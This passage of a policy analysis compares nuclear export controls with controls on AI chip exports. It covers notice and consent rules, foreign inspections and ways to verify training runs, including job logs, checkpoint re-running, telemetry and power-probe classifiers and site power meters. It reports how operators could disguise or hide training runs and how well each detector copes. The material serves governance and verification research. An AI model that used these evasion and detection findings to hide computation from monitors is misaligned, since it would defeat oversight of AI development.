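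The exporting state could require notice alone or also require its consent. Requiring consent lets it refuse a run and makes it easier to get answers to follow-up questions, since the run can't start until the exporter agrees. But it also gives developers a stronger reason to conceal or mislabel a run. If the exporter mainly wants to know about training, it would do better to require notice from every customer and make only those that worry it most get consent. The November rule already requires consent for one such group. Under either requirement, the exporter would have to detect undeclared runs from other records.

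### Cost, secrecy and lost sales

Filling in the notice would cost little compared with the training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run at the threshold would cost about $14 million. Waiting could be more expensive, since leaving 3,250 H100s idle for 15 days would waste about $2.3 million in rent. A developer that had to file 30 days ahead would normally have its answer before the chips were ready, but one that unexpectedly decided to extend a successful experiment might have to stop. It would make sense for the exporting state to let such runs continue while it reviews the notice.

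Nuclear suppliers have faced complaints about delay too. The U.S. Code (2014) makes it national policy to process requests for subsequent arrangements and export licenses in good time, so that other countries see the United States as a reliable supplier. That policy doesn't guarantee a quick answer, so a fixed deadline, after which the training run can go ahead, would give developers more certainty.

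The number of notices should be manageable. If all 4.3 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were used only to train models at the threshold, they could complete about 5,400 runs a year. Newer chips would raise this maximum, but most accelerators are used for other work and many are in the United States.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A competitor can use the date and size of a run to estimate when a new model will appear and how capable it might be. Nuclear companies accept public notices that list the sender, the recipient and the exact quantity, but competitors can learn much less about a company's plans from a uranium shipment. Notices of training runs would have to stay confidential. They could also leave out the model's design, code and training data, which the exporting state doesn't need to calculate how much compute the run uses.

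This might not satisfy a French developer, which might trust American officials to keep its plans from the press but not from its American competitors. The host government could instead hold the full notice and pass on only the chip numbers, dates and estimated operations, with the developer's name available on request. The exporting state would then learn that a large run was about to begin, but it would have to ask who was behind it. That loss of information may be acceptable for developers in friendly countries.

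Chip companies would also worry about losing customers. The chip industry's trade body, SIA (2025), complained that the Diffusion Rule's worldwide controls covered a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Requiring notice only for large training runs largely addresses this complaint, since a bank that uses 500 accelerators to detect fraud, for example, would never have to file one.

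Even a limited rule may drive away some large developers, especially if another country sells comparable chips without asking about their use. Requiring consent would probably drive away more of them than requiring notice, because the exporting state could refuse a training run after the developer had spent months preparing for it. Those who left might include the developers the state most wanted to know about, and it would then lose their business without being notified of their training runs.

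## Gaining access to foreign sites

A developer can start a training run without filing a notice, and an operator can file a false report. An inspector who visited the data center could count the chips and ask to see the logs. Although nuclear supplier states attach many other conditions to their exports, the United States, for the most part, can't send inspectors. GAO's 2011 audit found that none of the American agreements gave US officials a specific right to enter a site and check how well it protected American nuclear material.

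### Visits by permission

Host states promise to protect the nuclear material adequately, and most of the agreements let the two governments review and consult on the protection measures. American teams have visited sites with the host government's permission since 1974. They compare the measures they see, such as fences, alarms and guards, with the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines.

From 1994 through 2010 the teams made 55 visits, or about three a year. The site met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the agencies had lost the paperwork. These figures show that a written promise of adequate protection was often not enough. They do not measure how secure American material was in general, since the teams gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material or with new orders pending.

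Some visits led to improvements. One team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, video cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later went to the site and saw an armed guard and a 12-foot fence under construction, although their hosts did not let them into the building. At another site, staff described the American visit as a "tour" and said they had received no written recommendations. The supervisor of a research reactor in a third country objected to the team's assessment, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty.

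The agencies aimed to make a visit at least once every five years to each country that held enough American material to need the strictest protection. GAO estimated that they met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. They had never visited 12 facilities that had received such quantities of highly enriched uranium. In 13 of the 21 cases where a site's protection fell short, they took at least five years to return.

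A pending order gave the United States more influence. In two cases after 2000, a partner applied for highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. A chip exporter could use orders in the same way, and probably more often, because data centers regularly need new accelerators.

### Why the State Department did not seek access rights

GAO recommended that the State Department try to include access rights in new and renewed agreements. The department replied that all states consider physical protection a sovereign matter. It also feared that customers would buy from other suppliers with easier terms and that Americans would lose jobs as a result. The agencies' worries about reciprocity applied here too.

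The department also said its teams had been able to enter every site they asked to see. This is limited evidence of access, because officials may not ask to visit sites where they expect a refusal. GAO found signs of access problems in the agencies' own records, including in some high-income countries. The argument about lost sales is plausible, but the department gave no evidence for it.

According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the State Department said in August 2015 that it had not acted because it did not believe partners would accept access rights. Agreements that came into force after the audit did not include these rights, and by September 2016 Congress had not required them.

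The voluntary visits became more systematic. By 2014, teams had reached almost all the sites with the most dangerous quantities "when granted permission to visit". But a further GAO audit, reported in *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015), found 11 sites that no American team had visited for at least two decades. These sites together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department named access to key sites as one of the political obstacles to its nonproliferation work.

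### What the IAEA does instead

IAEA inspectors have the legal right of entry that American officials lack. They check that a host state has not diverted nuclear material, but not whether the guards and fences would stop a thief. The agency advises on physical security only when a state asks, and by the end of 2010 it had completed 49 advisory missions in about 30 countries.

The supplier state also learns little from IAEA inspections, because the IAEA keeps its data confidential and does not track material by supplier.

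American nuclear agreements typically include "fallback safeguards", which let the supplier arrange its own safeguards if the IAEA stops inspecting. Under the 1988 agreement between the United States and Japan, if either government learns that the IAEA is not applying safeguards as the agreement requires, it may have "access to all places and data, and any equipment or facility" needed to account for the material, and make "such independent measurements as may be deemed necessary".

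The right to fallback safeguards is much stronger than the right to consultation, but it applies only if the IAEA fails. American officials told GAO that they had never used fallback safeguards because they had not identified a case in which the IAEA was unable to do its job. A chip exporter has no equivalent of the IAEA to rely on, so it would need similar access from the start.

### The Saudi arrangement

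In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement that takes a middle course. The two governments negotiated extra inspection terms between themselves, and the IAEA will carry out the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- All enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication under the agreement must take place at "covered sites".
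- Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites and describe what each building contains and does.
- It must also report its nuclear imports from the United States and where they are, with yearly updates.
- Inspectors can visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there.

The IAEA will therefore know which imports are American, information it normally lacks. But Saudi Arabia sends these reports to the IAEA rather than to the United States.

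The Arms Control Association opposes the deal, partly because the extra rights seem to stop at the covered sites. Under an Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has not accepted, inspectors could also follow up suspicions at undeclared locations. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, is more positive, saying that the agency's powers over enrichment and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). But he was talking about particular activities, which does not really answer the critics' concern about hidden sites.

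AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted in early December that the agreement would enter into force later that month. The IAEA's board must also approve the inspection terms before nuclear cooperation can begin.

Applying the model to chips would make each data center with exported accelerators a covered site. An operator could not easily dismantle a cluster of 10,000 chips in a day, so inspections at 24 hours' notice would work well for counting chips. They would work less well for detecting training, because a computation leaves no residue like the traces nuclear inspectors find in environmental samples, and an operator can stop a run and alter its logs in much less than a day. Inspections of covered sites would also miss chips that smugglers had already moved elsewhere.

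### American end-use checks

The United States already has a way to inspect exported chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to carry out end-use checks, which are inspections before it issues a license and verifications after shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security stations a small number of export control officers at American embassies and consulates to make these visits, and one officer may cover several countries.

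American law cannot give these officers a right to enter a building in Malaysia. A buyer can agree to visits as a license condition, but the host government can still prevent them. Under its October 2022 policy, the Bureau may add a company to the Unverified List, which restricts its trade, if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, the Bureau can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter license requirements. A host government could therefore block a check for 120 days before the company faced those requirements, and a 90-day training run would be over by then.

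An officer who does get in can confirm that the buyer exists, that the site matches the license and that the chips are there. Checking every serial number in a large data center would take a long time, but a random sample can reveal a fairly small loss. If a share m of the chips is missing and the officer looks for n chips chosen at random from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

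P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In the earlier example of a chip balance, 1,200 of 116,000 chips were missing, or about 1%. An officer who looked for 290 of the 116,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the officer has to choose the serial numbers and see the chips themselves rather than a list on the operator's screen. If the fleet is spread over several cities, the sample has to cover every city.

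It is harder for the officer to find out whether the chips are being used for training. The officer can see whether thousands of chips share one fast network, which would mean the site could support a large training run. But servers training a model look much the same from the aisle as servers answering chatbot questions. To learn what the chips did last month, the officer needs customer contracts and usage logs, so the license or agreement should cover access to records as well as to the building.

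Both the withdrawn worldwide chip rule and the terms Chavez expected for the Gulf licenses provided for such visits. An exporter can trust its own officers, but the host state may suspect them of spying. A French or Indian developer may also not want American officials to read its contracts.

### Host regulators and private auditors

A host state's regulator can enter data centers under national law and keep any trade secrets it finds from leaving the country. This arrangement resembles physical protection in nuclear trade, where the host government is responsible for security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a related proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies and data centers, much as international bodies do for aviation and shipping.

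The exporter would have to trust the regulator, which is difficult if the host government has a stake in the result. Saudi Arabia owns Humain, for example, so a Saudi regulator would be inspecting its own government's company. A regulator may also lack the staff or records it needs, as Malaysia's trouble with chip imports suggests.

As another option, Belfield suggests that private auditors of the largest data centers receive continuous, anonymized reports on how much the chips are used. Inspections could follow later to check the reports against the site and confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips.

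An auditor can examine confidential records and pass on only a conclusion, such as whether any customer exceeded a reporting threshold. But an auditor chosen and paid by the operator may hesitate to report bad news. The exporting and host governments could reduce this problem by accrediting a pool of firms and assigning one to each data center, with fees paid from a common fund. This arrangement is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

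### An international agency for chips

Belfield's main proposal is an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA. It would develop safety standards, monitor whether countries follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. A country could not escape the rules for long by stockpiling advanced chips, because they soon become outdated.

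Belfield would start with a chip register and random audits of it. In-person inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might look at a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had disabled their remote monitoring. The American pharmaceutical industry raised a similar concern about secrets in the 1990s, when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

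Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments do not agree on the danger and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield answers the second point by noting that frontier training needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which are easy to find. This is a good argument that large data centers can be located, but it does not establish that an inspector could tell what their chips were computing.

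Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligent AI, which the institute considers a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². A technical body would coordinate verification, and its inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

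Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, that many would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, though they could pass 10²² in less than three weeks. To find hidden chips, the coalition would also use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, electricity data and "challenge inspections" of suspected sites.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead, but acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Inspectors would learn far more about training from continuous access than from an occasional visit, but an exporter that only wants to know about large runs does not need to monitor every group of 17 chips.

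### Access, trust, confidentiality and speed

| Inspector | Access | Trust | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter's officers | With host consent | High for the exporter, low for the host | Weak, since a foreign government sees the records | Available now, but a host can cause months of delay |
| Host regulator | Under national law | Doubtful if the state owns the operator | Strong | Days, if it has trained staff |
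| Accredited auditor | By contract or license | Depends on who chooses and pays | Strong, if it reports only conclusions | Days, once governments have accredited firms |
| International agency | By treaty | Potentially high on both sides | Strong, but the exporter may learn little | Years to create |

An international agency could not provide access to foreign sites in the near term. The IAEA began work in 1957 and did not have its model agreement on comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. A chip agency could perhaps move faster by copying the IAEA's methods, but several generations of accelerators would still be replaced before its first inspection.

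Of the other three, an auditor seems the best choice for routine visits, because host states and developers would probably accept an auditor more readily than American officers. The exporter could keep the right to inspect in case the auditor failed. For example, an agreement could allow audits on 24 hours' notice and let the exporter's officers inspect the site and its records themselves if the operator refused entry or the auditor did not report within 15 days. The wording could follow the clause with Japan, with chips and usage logs in place of nuclear material.

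The agreement would also have to state what the auditor tells the exporter. Under confidentiality rules like the IAEA's, the auditor could know the customer, dates and chip-hours of every large training run at a site but be unable to share any of it. To avoid this, the agreement could include a short list of facts to disclose, such as the number of chips found, the start and end dates of each large run, and the chips assigned to it. The auditor could withhold the developer's name unless the exporter gave a reason for asking.

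## Inferring training runs from chip records

An auditor who must report the dates and size of every large training run needs a way to determine them. The nuclear model's value for chips therefore depends largely on whether training leaves anything an outsider can measure, as a reactor leaves plutonium and an enrichment plant leaves enriched uranium.

### Training compared with enrichment

Sastry and colleagues compare AI development with uranium enrichment. Mines and mills produce yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories produce chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, which makes them easier to monitor. Parts of the chip supply chain are also more concentrated than the supply of nuclear dual-use goods. Each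 dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company carries out some steps in making chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable model. Nuclear controls grew over decades, mostly in response to crises, and are still a patchwork. The comparison also treats the chip as the material being processed, when it is the machine that does the processing. They suggest that an accelerator is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data center more like an enrichment plant.

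From a count of centrifuges, inspectors can estimate a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A count of chips supports the same kind of estimate for a training run. But inspectors at an enrichment plant can also check what the centrifuges have made by measuring the uranium going in and coming out. They could not do the same at a data center, which takes in electricity and data and produces a computer file.

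### What training leaves behind

Training does not use up chips the way a reactor uses up fuel. After 90 days of training, a chip can start another job, and any wear would look much the same as wear from 90 days of other heavy work.

The same chips can train models and serve users. Centrifuges can likewise make reactor fuel or weapons material, but a sample of the uranium shows how far the plant has enriched it. No comparable sample shows how a chip was used. The number format doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving either. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers have trained large models with the 8-bit numbers that people often associate with serving users.

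Inspectors who miss a month of plutonium production may still find the plutonium a year later. Computing time leaves no such stock, so an exporter that misses a month of training has to rely on records made at the time.

The lasting product of training is the model's weights, and anyone who has them can copy them without leaving a trace. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so a balance of receipts and shipments would never show a loss. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon is often not enough to get one, because the builder still needs the material, but someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to train the model and can do without most of the chips.

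### An inventory gives only a ceiling

Counting accelerators is easier than inferring training runs from the count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to AI chips, at a direct cost below or very roughly similar to what states accept for nuclear inspections. Even a perfect count only sets an upper limit on how much training could have happened.

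Suppose a host state has 100,000 H100s. In 30 days at 40% utilization, the whole fleet could perform

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

A tenth of the fleet could do slightly more in a year:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Either run would reach the threshold in the California and New York laws. In the second case, 90,000 chips would serve ordinary customers all year. The register would correctly list 100,000 chips in both cases, and even if nobody had trained anything.

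The chip equivalent of breakout time is the time a fleet needs to reach a legal threshold, assuming that all its chips can work together:

| H100s in the fleet | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A chip count can rule out a large training run where the fleet is small, but an exporter that wants to be sure should assume an efficient developer. At 40% utilization, a developer would need about 8,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that training runs commonly reach about 50% utilization. At that rate, and with 8-bit numbers, about 3,200 H100s would be enough, so a host state with 5,000 could complete the run. The register would therefore rule out such a run only in the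 host states with the smallest fleets, which probably worry an exporter least.

### Obligations that pass to the product

Nuclear supplier states do more than count equipment. Their conditions also cover what the equipment makes, such as plutonium "produced through the use of" an American reactor.

When only some of the fuel carries a supplier's conditions, the parties can divide the product in proportion. If a quarter of the uranium in a reactor is Australian-obligated, for example, Australia's safeguards office treats a quarter of the resulting plutonium as Australian-obligated too. This works because plutonium can be divided and any gram can substitute for another, so the operator can keep a quarter of it under Australian conditions and handle the rest under whatever other rules apply.

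The same rule is hard to apply to a model. Suppose a developer trains one with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 2 × 10²⁵ of them on exported American accelerators and the rest on chips that carry no conditions. If the American chips count as equipment, like a reactor, the whole model is obligated, and it would be even if they had done only 1% of the work. If they count as an input, like fuel, 40% of the model is obligated. But each parameter depends on the whole run, so the developer cannot separate out that 40% and sell the rest, and in practice a consent right would cover either the whole model or none of it.

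A chip agreement would therefore need a cutoff above which its conditions covered the whole model. A percentage cutoff would be easy to avoid, because the developer could dilute the American share by training more elsewhere. An absolute cutoff, such as 10²⁵ operations on exported chips, would be harder to get around. The model in the example would exceed it, and later training could not bring the model back under.

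Successor models cause another problem because a developer can use one model's answers to train another, a technique called distillation, on chips that carry no conditions. Nuclear obligations can follow plutonium through recycling into new fuel because each generation of fuel contains a measurable quantity of it. A distilled model contains no measurable share of the model it learned from, so the exporter would have to rely on the developer to disclose the link.

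The bookkeeping also fails because models can be copied. Transferring obligated plutonium leaves the total unchanged, but a developer can make a thousand copies of an obligated model. If the developer publishes the weights, the exporter can no longer decide who has them.

Inherited obligations could still provide some information. The agreement could require a training record for each obligated model, listing the sites, dates, chips and number of operations. The exporter could ask for this record whenever the developer wanted to sell the model or send it abroad. But this would not reveal a model the developer kept secret.

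### The rescinded control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule that resembled the nuclear "produced through" rule. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A companion provision extended US jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American export rules. Under that provision, a foreign developer could have needed an American license to transfer its own model because of the chips it was trained on.

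The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced this control before rescinding it in November 2026, so there is no record of whether officials could have detected a transfer of weights or traced a model to particular chips. They would probably have depended on developers to apply for licenses, since a file sent over the internet does not pass through customs. The control also covered transfers rather than training, so developers would have applied after the run was over.

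### Job logs

If the exporter can't detect a run from the chips or the model, it needs evidence of how the data center used its chips. The easiest source is the software that assigns chips to customers, which records who had which chips and when. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating a customer's computing from such data. The estimate gives the amount of computing but not necessarily its purpose, so the paper distinguishes compute accounting from "workload classification", which identifies the type of work.

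Cloud providers already keep many of these records for billing. A customer that wants to disguise training as other work cannot normally edit the provider's logs, although it can split the work among several providers. The records are less reliable when the operator itself wants to deceive a regulator, because it can alter or falsify its own logs. The exporter then needs a way to check whether the logged work really happened.

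### Re-running samples of a declared run

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. During the run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. It also gives the auditor a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the record. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after receiving the hashes. For each step, the auditor loads the preceding checkpoint, repeats the computation with the same data and compares the results. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, bases this choice on random numbers generated after the developer has committed to its records, so the developer cannot prepare only the steps that the auditor will check.

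Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested the idea on the fine-tuning of language models, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. They reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also calculated that an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking a false step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. These odds are poor for a client who wants every step done correctly. An exporter looking for large deceptions would have much better odds, since 10 checks would almost certainly find a false step if half of the declared steps were false.

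Exact comparison is harder across different hardware. Badash and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye* that different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. These small differences can grow over a long run, so an honest developer could fail the check. *Hawkeye* addresses this problem; according to Xia and colleagues, it can reproduce the matrix multiplications of Nvidia accelerators exactly on an ordinary processor. *OVIG* (2026) instead repeats intervals of training on a committee's own accelerators and tolerates some numerical variation.

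An auditor can also use the method to check a claim that the chips were serving users. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that predicts the exact outputs of language models on four kinds of Nvidia accelerator, including the A100 and H100. If an operator hid a training run by inventing 10% of its chatbot traffic, an auditor who tried to reproduce 30 randomly chosen answers would have a 96% chance of choosing at least one that the declared model never produced. The operator could instead exaggerate how long real answers took, so the auditor would also need to time the work.

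Re-running is close to usable for fine-tuning, but no one has shown that it works for a frontier run on thousands of chips. The auditor needs the weights, the training data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the checks on a separate "trusted cluster" that both sides have secured. The main weakness of re-running is that it tests only declared work, so a developer could pass every check on one run while training another, undeclared model.

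### Recognizing training from a chip's behavior

To find undeclared training, a verifier can look for physical differences between training and other work. Training repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many operations, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Serving users requires only the forward pass.

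Accelerators already measure quantities such as their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second. The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU, including 421 in which they disguised the training. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the models or data. When they tested it on kinds of disguise that were not in its training data, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

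The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that involved no training. At that rate, a site running 1,000 ordinary jobs would have about 30 flagged by mistake, so the classifier would be more useful for choosing which jobs to investigate than for proving a breach. The largest tests used eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier run uses. But larger runs may be easier to detect, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training that used several GPUs.

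A cloud provider could use this method on its customers today, but an exporter that distrusts the operator could not, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say the method would in that case need hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The optimizer update was especially easy to recognize because it causes a brief dip in power. Four ways of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%, and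 the classifier still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth mixed short bursts of a light form of fine-tuning into ordinary service, which cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule to detect the dip raised it to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognize training. The monitor therefore did not need examples of every way to disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary service, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator runs training while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor may later miss training without showing any sign of a fault.

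One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good rate for a single chip, but at the same rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier could choose to respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, which would also suit the search for large runs. Both probe experiments used one H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. The equipment exists, but fitting and guarding a probe on every accelerator would be a major task, and the verifier would need continuous access to the site.

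### Power and network data for a whole site

A meter on a data center's main power supply would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Serving chatbot users doesn't produce this regular pattern because their requests arrive at irregular times.

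In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

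These results come from simulated data rather than a real data center. The meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar schedule could trigger it. Still, the method suits an exporter well because it targets large, synchronized runs and does not expose the customer's data.

Power data are less useful for estimating the size of a run. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing an energy reading could miss, as a share of the machine's declared peak capacity. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100s, the share was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The share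 fell to 0.059 when the operator faced the most restrictions and the verifier could re-run the declared work.

Even at the lowest figure, a large fleet could hide a lot of computation. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the A100 result held for them, the exporter could not rule out about 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, which is above the AI Act's threshold. For a site with 10,000 chips, the figure would be a tenth of that.

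Network data could narrow the uncertainty. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, so the traffic shows which of them are working as a group. Baker and colleagues describe "network taps", which would intercept this traffic for a verifier to compare with the declared work. Both governments would vet the devices, and the analysis would take place on a trusted cluster. Suitable taps might fit existing data centers, but Baker and colleagues list both the taps' design and the analysis of the traffic as open problems. The taps could also expose the model and its data if their security failed.

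### Records signed by the chip

The most complete record would come from the chip itself, which could log its work and sign the log with a secret key so that the operator could not alter it unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart suggested, for example, monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, as they do in training. They thought this could be feasible in less than three years.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which each accelerator would carry a separate "guarantee processor" protected by a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done and restrict what it could do in future. In principle, the exporter could receive a signed statement of how many operations a chip had performed for training, without seeing the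 model.

The exporter and the host state would both have to trust the device. A host state might suspect that an American-designed processor contained a backdoor for American intelligence. Aarne and Petrie propose international review of the design, inspectors in the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors who tested one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device.

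Some current chips can sign reports about their identity, a capability that Nvidia's location tool uses, but a trustworthy record of training is much further off. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might have to be replaced, so an exporter could wait years for signed training records while millions of older accelerators remained in use. In the meantime, it could rely more on information from employees, since large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs the closest to being ready, although a determined government or company might keep its staff quiet.

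### What each kind of evidence shows

Job logs are the only currently available source that can cover all five facts in the table, but a dishonest operator can falsify them. The other sources are mostly useful for checking parts of the logs. "Owner" means the owner of the chips, and "user" means the developer that trained the model.

| Evidence | Location | Owner | User | Purpose | Size of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
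| Chip register | Recorded site | Yes | No | No | Ceiling only |
| Location check | Approximate | No | No | No | No |
| Job logs | Yes | Usually | Yes | As the customer declares it | Good estimate if honest |
| Re-run samples | No | No | No | Confirms declared work | Supports the declared figure |
| Chip telemetry | No | No | No | Training or other work | Rough, from chips and hours |
| Current probe | Monitored chip | No | No | Training or other work | Rough, if on every chip |
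| Site power meter | Monitored site | No | No | Suggests synchronized training | Duration and a loose upper limit |
| Network taps | Monitored site | No | No | Could test the declared purpose | Number of chips working together |
| Signed chip records | If combined with a location check | If matched to the register | If linked to a customer account | Potentially detailed | Potentially precise |

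## Responding to a breach, and keeping other suppliers in line

Most of this evidence reaches an exporter only while the host state cooperates. A host government can stop forwarding job logs, turn an auditor away or let an operator disconnect a power meter, and it has little reason not to if it faces no consequences. Nuclear supplier states can threaten to cut off supply and, in extreme cases, demand their exports back. These threats work only if the host state can't easily buy the same goods elsewhere, so the main suppliers also try to hold one another to common terms.

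### The right of return

The United States has the right to demand its nuclear exports back only after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards. Late reports, refused visits and even unauthorized transfers do not trigger this right.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, as reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), add another trigger for the return of exported items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the host state should agree on other ways to verify peaceful use. If the host state rejects those measures, it should let the supplier take the items back.

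There seems to be no public record of the United States enforcing its right of return. Host states have returned American fuel, but by agreement. A government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to hand over its plutonium when asked, and nobody can ship back a power reactor that has run for years. The right is probably more useful as a legal ground for ending cooperation than as a way to recover material or equipment.

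Accelerators are much easier to transport, but returning them would not undo a training run, because the developer would still have the model. The exporter could demand that the developer delete the weights, but it could not confirm that no copy remained.

### Mandatory termination and the waiver

The more practical remedy is to stop selling. Kerr and Nikitin explain that Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a country without nuclear weapons if the president determines that, since March 10, 1978, it has done any of the following:

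- detonated a nuclear device
- ended its IAEA safeguards or materially violated them
- carried out work of "direct significance" for making nuclear explosives, without enough progress toward stopping.

The United States must also end exports to any country that materially violates their agreement or helps another country get nuclear explosives. A persistent refusal to report could count as a material violation, provided the agreement requires reports.

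The ban begins only when the president makes the determination. The president can also waive it by finding that a cutoff would seriously harm US nonproliferation aims or endanger American security. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to pass a joint resolution against the waiver, but the president could veto that resolution.

This discretion is useful because an automatic cutoff over a minor breach might end inspections along with the trade. But a host state with close ties to Washington can reasonably expect a waiver, which makes the threat of a cutoff much weaker.

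### India's "peaceful" explosion

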